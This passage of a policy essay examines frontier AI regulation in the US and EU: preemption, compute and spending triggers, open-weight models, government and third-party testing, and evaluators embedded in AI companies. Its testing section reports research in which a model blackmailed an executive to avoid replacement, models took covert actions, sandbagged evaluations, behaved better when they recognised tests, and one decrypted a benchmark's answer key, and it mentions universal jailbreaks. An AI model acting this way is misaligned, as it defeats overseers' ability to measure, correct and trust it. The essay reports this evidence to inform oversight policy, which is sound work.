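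Party membership is a poor guide to lawmakers' views on whether states should regulate AI. Nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws, and Maloy, a Republican, wants Utah to remain free to legislate. Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored a bill to stop states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones before she proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed.

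The best argument for a ceiling is that frontier models are national products. A developer can't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state could set the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act's uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. For frontier safety, however, that patchwork is still mostly a prediction. The three existing laws are so alike that most of a developer's current compliance costs come from the duties themselves rather than from differences between states.

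So far, more evidence supports a floor than a ceiling. States wrote the first frontier laws, and Obernolte and Trahan borrowed heavily from them. Illinois required independent audits before any federal bill did, and a ceiling in 2025 would have prevented it from doing so. A floor also limits the damage if Congress gets the federal duties wrong, although it can't help companies that face an unreasonable state law.

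The move from ceilings to floors has given companies less reason to support a federal statute. The earlier bills offered them a single set of rules in exchange for stricter duties. With a floor, they would get the duties and might still face different requirements in each state. But even the ceiling had not won over the whole industry. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA was not among the nine organisations whose praise Trahan's office published in July, when the bill still displaced the state laws.

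## Deciding which models and companies are covered

Whether Congress chooses a floor or a ceiling, its statute must define which companies it binds. A law that imposed safety duties on everyone who trains a model would burden students and small firms, and one that named today's leading companies would soon be out of date. Legislators therefore write a *trigger*, a test that determines whether the duties apply. The main candidates are training compute, the model's capabilities, the company's size or spending, and how people use the model.

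California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists some of the qualities the state wants in a test for which developers are covered. The test should be simple, developers should be able to tell before training whether they qualify, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Training compute meets these criteria better than measured capability does, but it measures the effort that goes into a model rather than the danger the model poses.

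### Estimating training compute

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the usual case for using training compute to decide which models are covered. Among models of the same type, more training compute generally means more capability. Officials can define and verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold exempts small developers, who can't afford to reach it.

For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

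C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

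C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk and below California's threshold of 10^26. If the developer trained the same model on 42 trillion tokens, the training compute would be about 1.01 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to several small models. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another with 600 million parameters comes to 1.3 × 10^23 because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

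The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, a developer can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25.

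A harder problem is deciding which operations to count. The Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data (training material that a model has written), even if the developer discards most of it. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. The state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, but they don't mention synthetic data, so two careful lawyers could reach different totals for the same model.

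### The triggers now in law

| Law | Kind of trigger | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Compute and type of output | As a guide, more than 10^23 operations, and the model generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capability, presumed from compute | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| EU AI Act, modified model | Compute | The modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute |
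| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developer | Compute | More than 10^26 operations |
| California, New York and Illinois, large frontier developer | Compute and company size | As above, plus revenue over $500 million in the previous year |
| South Korea, safety duties | Compute | 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Sensitive areas such as hiring, or use in regulated products |
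| China, filing duty | Use | A public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people |

The EU's first threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it, because it can do only one kind of task.

The one-third rule for modified models protects companies that adapt someone else's work. For the model in the example above, a third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than most adaptations need. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, as Freshfields explains. The original provider can't use the rule to avoid duties because, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, any further training by the provider belongs to the same model. California and New York reach a similar result by counting a company as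 a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself.

Each tenfold increase in a threshold excludes many models. As of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. As of May 2026, it listed around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 and only three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports these figures and infers that the state laws would reach only xAI and OpenAI. The laws would probably reach more companies, because many developers don't publish their compute and Epoch can list only models whose compute it can estimate.

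Some bills have based coverage on spending instead. New York's original RAISE Act covered developers whose compute costs exceeded $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses revenue. A Michigan bill still has similar spending tests, which CSIS thinks are aimed at cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, reported to have cost about $6 million.

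### How capability escapes a compute threshold

The same amount of computation gets cheaper every year. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Many more companies could then train models above a threshold meant for a few rich ones. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In the three states, the revenue test would exempt many of these models' developers from the main duties.

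Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The cost projection doesn't isolate this effect, because it also reflects cheaper hardware. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), gives a better example. OpenAI's o3-mini, the small version of a reasoning model, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. A single pair of models can't establish how fast compute requirements fall, but the rate matters. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25 after about three years and four months. If it fell by two-thirds a year, the same drop would take just over two years.

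*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a faster way to reduce the compute. The small model inherits much of the large one's ability, but the Commission's guidelines leave the large model's compute out of the small model's total. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out of its definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. According to CSIS, one reason for the change is that naming one technique in a statute would not help if developers found another way to make small models powerful.

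The thresholds also leave out compute used at run time. A reasoning model usually gives better answers when it works on a problem for longer, so a customer with a large budget can get more ability out of the same weights. Caputo (2025) warned that regulators had based their rules on the assumption that ever larger initial training runs would drive progress, just as evidence against it was accumulating. This criticism is weaker against the state laws, which count reinforcement learning along with the initial run, so a developer can't escape them by moving compute from one training stage to another. But a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can still make a model much more capable, and so can run-time compute.

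Compute thresholds also don't account for how many copies of a model are running. Ball and Ramakrishnan question whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined, suggests that the number of agents deserves separate attention.

### Measuring capability or use instead

Under EU law, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission doesn't treat the required capability level as fixed, so it rises as the best models improve. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it suits some dangers badly, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better model comes out.

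A fixed level of capability would solve that problem if anyone could specify it. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models with "similar general capability" to those above its compute threshold. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) called the condition largely unintelligible because the bill didn't define the benchmark or what counted as similar. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

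Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two further objections to capability triggers. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and a company has a reason not to run a test if a bad result brings new duties. The EU's presumption reduces the second problem for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because a provider can rebut it only with evidence that its model is weaker than the best ones. Below that threshold, the incentive to avoid testing remains.

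Basing rules on how a model is used makes sense for harms that depend on the setting. The same model poses different risks when it screens loan applications and when it writes poems, and the lender is well placed to check for discrimination. But the lender can't detect that a model learned during training to deceive people. Rules on use can also apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered any AI decision with a material effect on access to a job. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Maldonado recommends keeping rules on use as a separate layer that supplements frontier laws.

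### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal is *entity-based regulation*, in which a characteristic of the company triggers the duties. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. (Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.)

Some proponents of regulating AI companies as a whole compare them with banks. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages its risks badly, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. AI products can also change after release, because companies continually change their models, tools and safeguards.

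Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's monitoring software. A company might have a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. An entity-based law can deal with all these cases. It also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as new, because the company can report on all its systems at regular intervals.

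The most obvious objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

Their second objection is harder to answer. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law that covers only big spenders will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, although they think the companies at the frontier would still need rules of their own. California's legislature knowingly left the same gap. In SB 53, it found that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

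The state laws use revenue to define large developers, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale could train the world's most capable model without counting as one. Spending is a better measure of what a company may be about to build. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers only companies with both high spending and some earnings, so it could also leave out that laboratory.

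The state laws are already a compromise between the two approaches. They use compute to define who is a frontier developer and revenue to determine who has the main duties. Many of those duties concern the company's conduct rather than a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

### A trigger for AGI, and who would update it

No available test can identify AGI before someone builds it, because definitions of AGI describe what a finished system can do, and compute and spending measure only what goes into it. A law can, however, identify the companies that are able to build AGI and are trying to. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text does this by covering research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing reasoning comparable to or better than typical human cognition. Proving that aim would be much easier than proving that a company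 had built AGI, because a regulator could often rely on the company's own statements. OpenAI and others, for example, say openly that they want to build AGI.

Several triggers, applied at different times, would probably work best. High spending on general-purpose AI would bring a company under supervision before it started a training run. The company would have to notify the regulator of any planned run above a compute threshold, as the EU already requires. Stricter duties would then depend on the model's capabilities, which the company would have to test during and after training. The spending test would be especially useful if AI systems took over much of AI research. They might discover a design that needed far less compute, and the next model could then fall below every compute threshold, but the company would still be covered because of its spending.

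Any numerical threshold in such a law will need revision. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* warns that a threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time, and that legislators tend to leave out a way to update it unless someone fights for one. The EU has the strongest update mechanism. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new act of the European Parliament. As of July 2026, the compute threshold was still the original 10^25.

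In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's office will include any recommended updates in an annual report from 2028. Leaving the decision to elected legislators is more democratic, but it is slow for a technology in which a small model can match the previous year's best. A statute could let the regulator change the threshold immediately and give the legislature a fixed period to overrule the change.

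### Open-weight models a few months behind

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The best of these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a trigger that covers only the most advanced models leaves only a short time before similar abilities become available to everyone.

The laws in force apply to open-weight models. In the EU, the provider of an open model with systemic risk has the same duties as the provider of a closed one. The state laws have no open-weight exception, and SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in the three states can use their models. But a foreign laboratory that gives its best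 model away may fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, and a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

Duties that apply after an open-weight model is released do little, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who removes the model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training stays far below the EU's one-third threshold and so doesn't become a provider. A law that covers open-weight models therefore has to impose its duties before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights. This could deprive researchers and small companies of models they can inspect and adapt freely, so a trigger based on specific dangerous abilities would be fairer here than one based on compute.

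Even a well-designed trigger can't cover a developer that ignores it. Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate AI use within their own countries much more easily than AI development at the global frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider restrictions on possessing powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that the restrictions would work without intensive international cooperation. They have more confidence in large investments to protect critical infrastructure, including defences that use frontier AI.

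The lag between closed and downloadable models gives governments a little time to prepare. If tests show that a new closed model can break into hospital software, officials can assume that a downloadable model will be able to do the same within months, and can help hospitals fix the flaws before then. A few months is much less useful against biological weapons, because vaccines and detection systems usually take longer to develop and distribute.

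## Testing and auditing what developers claim

A warning of this kind is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and developers design and run most of those tests themselves. Outsiders checking a developer's claims need access to the model and the skill to test it. Increasingly, they also need a way to tell whether the model is behaving differently because it has detected the test.

### From a test result to a decision

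Under a typical safety framework, a developer measures a model's dangerous ability and compares the result with a threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then argues in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic went through this process in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one test, reported in the model's system card (a safety report that accompanies a release), it asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level of danger at which its framework requires stricter protection. It therefore released the model with filters against weapons-related answers and tighter security for the weights.

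A capability test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a low score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor instructions or tools. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle score, for example, changed greatly with different software. A high score on the biological test also doesn't prove that an amateur could build a working weapon, because the test covered written plans and left out the laboratory work, where many amateurs would probably fail.

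The threshold is a choice about how much danger to tolerate. No experiment could show that a score of 63% is too high and 50% is acceptable. A developer that makes this choice alone is deciding how much risk other people should bear, which is a good reason for a public authority to set, or at least approve, the threshold.

Tests of safeguards mostly measure how hard an attacker has to work. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. That improvement would stop many casual attackers, but not a determined group willing to spend a weekend on it.

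Even a perfect test result leaves room for failure. If a safeguard holds in all of n independent attempts, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

3/n

Even if 1,000 test attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a service that receives a million similar requests a day could fail 3,000 times daily. This estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers look for requests that nobody has tested.

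Engineers call the written argument at the end a *safety case*, a term they already used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a developer could make:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- it might be able to, but outside controls would stop it;
- it could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to try;
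- other AI systems, which are themselves credible, judge it to be safe.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the easiest to support with tests, and developers have relied on it most. Once a model has that ability, the developer must rely on other arguments, which are much harder to test.

A safety case sets out its reasoning so that outsiders can challenge particular steps, but the reasoning may still be poor. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft not long before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In his official review of the accident (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people working on the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

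### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 covers the first half of this process, the test and the threshold, but only for hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

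A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The public may have to wait longer, since that period covers only the time before the release to partners. The order attaches no safeguards to a designation and doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control.

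Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it does not affect any power the government has under other laws. Whether the voluntary review has become a licence in practice therefore depends on how officials use those powers.

At the start of the order, the administration attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and says it wants the best technology used quickly against threats. If rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to a model that finds security flaws before criminals have anything similar, they can fix some of those flaws in time. A long approval process would take away some of that lead.

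The agencies met their August 1 deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House didn't publish the framework, although only its benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

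In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right called for publication of the White House's AI review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, because the White House had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

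Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a published set of hacking tasks would show attackers which skills matter most, and developers could train their models on the answers. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure. A small developer could learn whom to contact, how the government will protect the developer's weights and how to dispute a designation without learning anything about the tasks.

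The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

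Such assessors would be independent of the developers but much less so of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres and already pays them for other work. The assessors could probably catch technical mistakes, but they would be less able to resist a political decision to designate one company's model and overlook another's.

The Congressional Research Service identifies two practical problems with the order. The order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how new work will be funded. The government also collects sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems, which makes those systems a target for the attackers it is trying to stop.

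### CAISI and the AI Security Institute

Outside the classified programme, the main American government tester is CAISI, which is part of NIST. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. Under Executive Order 14409, NIST has only a consulting role.

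CAISI has had little money for this work. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. A single large training run can cost many times that.

CAISI can test a model whose weights are public without the company's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The result is useful to anyone choosing a model, but CAISI's mandate also includes protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, so a foreign developer has some reason to want another evaluator to check CAISI's findings.

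Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of that year it had tested over 30 models. It has no legal right of access, so developers decide what to provide and when. The institute avoids certifying any model as safe and describes its evaluations as only partial.

That caution is sensible, but it makes the results awkward to use in law. A company can truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model, and customers may take this as approval. The institute has no power to delay the release if it finds something alarming. The EU, by contrast, has strong powers to demand access but few people to use them.

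Private evaluators have less leverage than either. METR had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model during testing, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. This made the results hard to interpret. METR could have refused to test on those terms, but then the public would have learned even less.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

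Policymakers increasingly turn to evaluators to reduce AI risks. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes how these evaluators audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. An evaluator that depends on a few large clients has a reason not to upset them. It can protect a client without falsifying anything, by accepting a narrow question or agreeing to leave an embarrassing week out of the investigation period.

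| Who appoints the evaluator | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The parties can start quickly and choose a specialist | The developer can replace a critical evaluator |
| The developer, from a licensed or registered pool | The FRONTIER Act | The state can set minimum standards and expel bad evaluators | Evaluators still compete for the developer's business |
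| The government | California's AB 1 | The developer can't choose a lenient evaluator | The state has to find and keep scarce experts |

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit, and the plants in this group then polluted less.

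The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Smoke is also easier to recheck than an AI model, because a second inspector can use the same instrument on the same chimney. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that professional pride will make up for a conflict of interest.

California has considered every arrangement in the table. SB 1047, from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required developers to retain an auditor every year. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models within the state government. An early version of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030, but legislators had dropped them by September 2025, when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed the bill.

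Other Californian proposals focused on the auditors. AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would require anyone carrying out an AI audit mandated by state law to first enrol with the state, pay a fee and describe their methods. The state would keep reports of misconduct for as long as the auditor remained enrolled and for ten years afterwards. Another bill, sponsored by the non-profit Fathom, would have the state designate private "independent verification organisations". The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of that bill cites the state's Board of Accountancy, which supervises accountants, a much older auditing profession.

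AI evaluators don't yet have detailed standards like those that financial auditors apply, which accountants have argued over for decades. Each evaluator has to choose the tests, and two honest evaluators might choose very different ones. Registration can exclude frauds, but the profession would still have to develop its standards.

### Evaluators inside the company: California's AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on December 7, 2026. It would rewrite SB 53, which followed the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. SB 53 gave California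 plenty of company-designed risk management and disclosure but not much public verification.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. The state would assign *embedded evaluators* to large developers, which the bill defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This spending test, unlike SB 53's revenue test, would cover a laboratory that has no products on sale.

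The bill would also give evaluators and officials more facts to act on. Companies would have to report loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the text, the bill would cut the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. It would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, as a catastrophic risk.

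The closest precedent for an embedded evaluator is probably the resident inspector at an American nuclear power plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each site, where they can walk around, read records and attend meetings without waiting for an annual visit. The commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry, but a plant can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. The commission reassigns inspectors after at most seven years so they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

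Evaluators embedded in an AI laboratory would need to follow research that changes every few weeks, and anyone able to do so could earn far more by joining the company. Those who hoped to work there later would have a conflict of interest even though the state had appointed them. Evaluators would also see very valuable trade secrets, so the state would need strict rules on confidentiality and on whom they could work for afterwards.

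In return, the state could appoint an evaluator to work inside the company and ask why a team cancelled or shortened a test. An annual auditor might not learn this from the records the company chose to keep. The evaluator also wouldn't have to accept limits like those OpenAI set for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, provided the law gave the evaluator a right of access as well as office space.

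Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring the bill, which follows November recommendations from Governor Newsom's administration for independent testing during training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He lists several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who have spoken in its favour, though their employers may disagree. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the Great American AI Act, if Congress passed it as drafted, could conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements.

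### When a model recognises the test

An evaluator with full access and no conflict of interest could still reach the wrong conclusion, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Many tests are easy to recognise because they have tidy file names, fictional companies and conveniently timed temptations to misbehave.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. People and models both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on conversations, which is a problem because the most worrying tests involve agents.

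Recognising a test matters because it may change how a model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

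A simple formula shows how such a gap could mislead a regulator. Let p be the rate of misbehaviour when the model takes the situation to be real, q the rate when it recognises a test, and r the share of tests it recognises. The evaluator observes:

rq + (1 − r)p

With p = 55.1%, q = 6.5% and r = 90%, the evaluator would observe a rate of about 11%, a fifth of the rate in situations the model takes to be real. This calculation is only an illustration, because the numbers come from one contrived scenario and a model's statement about its situation is imperfect evidence of what drives its behaviour. But it shows that the error grows as models get better at recognising tests, even if their behaviour in real use stays the same.

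*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports on a project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as hiding information or quietly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they might be being tested. The study provides causal evidence that greater awareness of this reduced covert actions and less awareness increased them, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

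The problem had begun to affect release decisions by early 2026. Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned so frequently that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment from the results without considerable further work. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card. Anthropic would have fully complied with a law that required only an outside test and a published result.

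Ability scores can also be wrong. Anthropic found that on two of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a web-search test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the test, and then found and decrypted the answers. Two questions hardly change a score on a test that size, but the same behaviour on a small test of dangerous abilities could make a model look more capable than it is.

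Regulators have more to fear from *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere had one team train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably by studying the models' answers, and methods that examined the models' internal workings raised false alarms. Further training worked better, since a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding any ability.

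### Writing a law around imperfect tests

An evaluator who can only send questions to a model, as a customer does, can't retrain it to look for hidden abilities. That requires the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the training under supervision. The European Commission can demand this kind of access. American evaluators mostly depend on whatever access a company offers, so a right to retrain the model may help them more than a longer testing period.

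A law can also treat good and bad test results differently. Clear evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon should trigger duties immediately, because further tests won't make the ability disappear. A clean result deserves less weight, particularly if the model detected that it was being tested. Legislators should therefore be wary of giving a company legal protection in exchange for passing an audit. Such protection would encourage companies to look for the least rigorous audit available, and would leave injured people worse off when the audit was wrong.

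Evaluators can make tests more informative by building them from records of real use, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Developers can also look for the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and suppress them. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misbehaviour sometimes increased. A regulator could require companies to report such checks alongside their test results, along with how often the model mentioned being tested. This would take little extra work, since developers already have the transcripts.

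More general systems will be harder to test and audit. A model that only translates documents can fail in a limited number of ways, and a tester can sample most of them. An agent that does research, writes software and directs other agents can meet situations that no tester thought of, and a realistic test of a month-long project might take weeks and cost a great deal. Such an agent will also have many of the dangerous abilities that testers look for, so its developer can no longer argue that it cannot cause serious harm.

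The developer then has to show that its controls would work or that the model is trustworthy. A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of trustworthiness more than tests of controls, because evaluators can test controls without guessing at the model's intentions. They can instruct it to behave as harmfully as it can and see whether the monitoring catches it. For a system approaching AGI, a legislature would do better to require strong evidence about controls, and to keep collecting incident reports after release, than to make release depend on the model's good behaviour in a test.

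## The power to stop a model

Testing a model protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market worldwide, using a law written for exports and without publishing its evidence.

### Eighteen days in June

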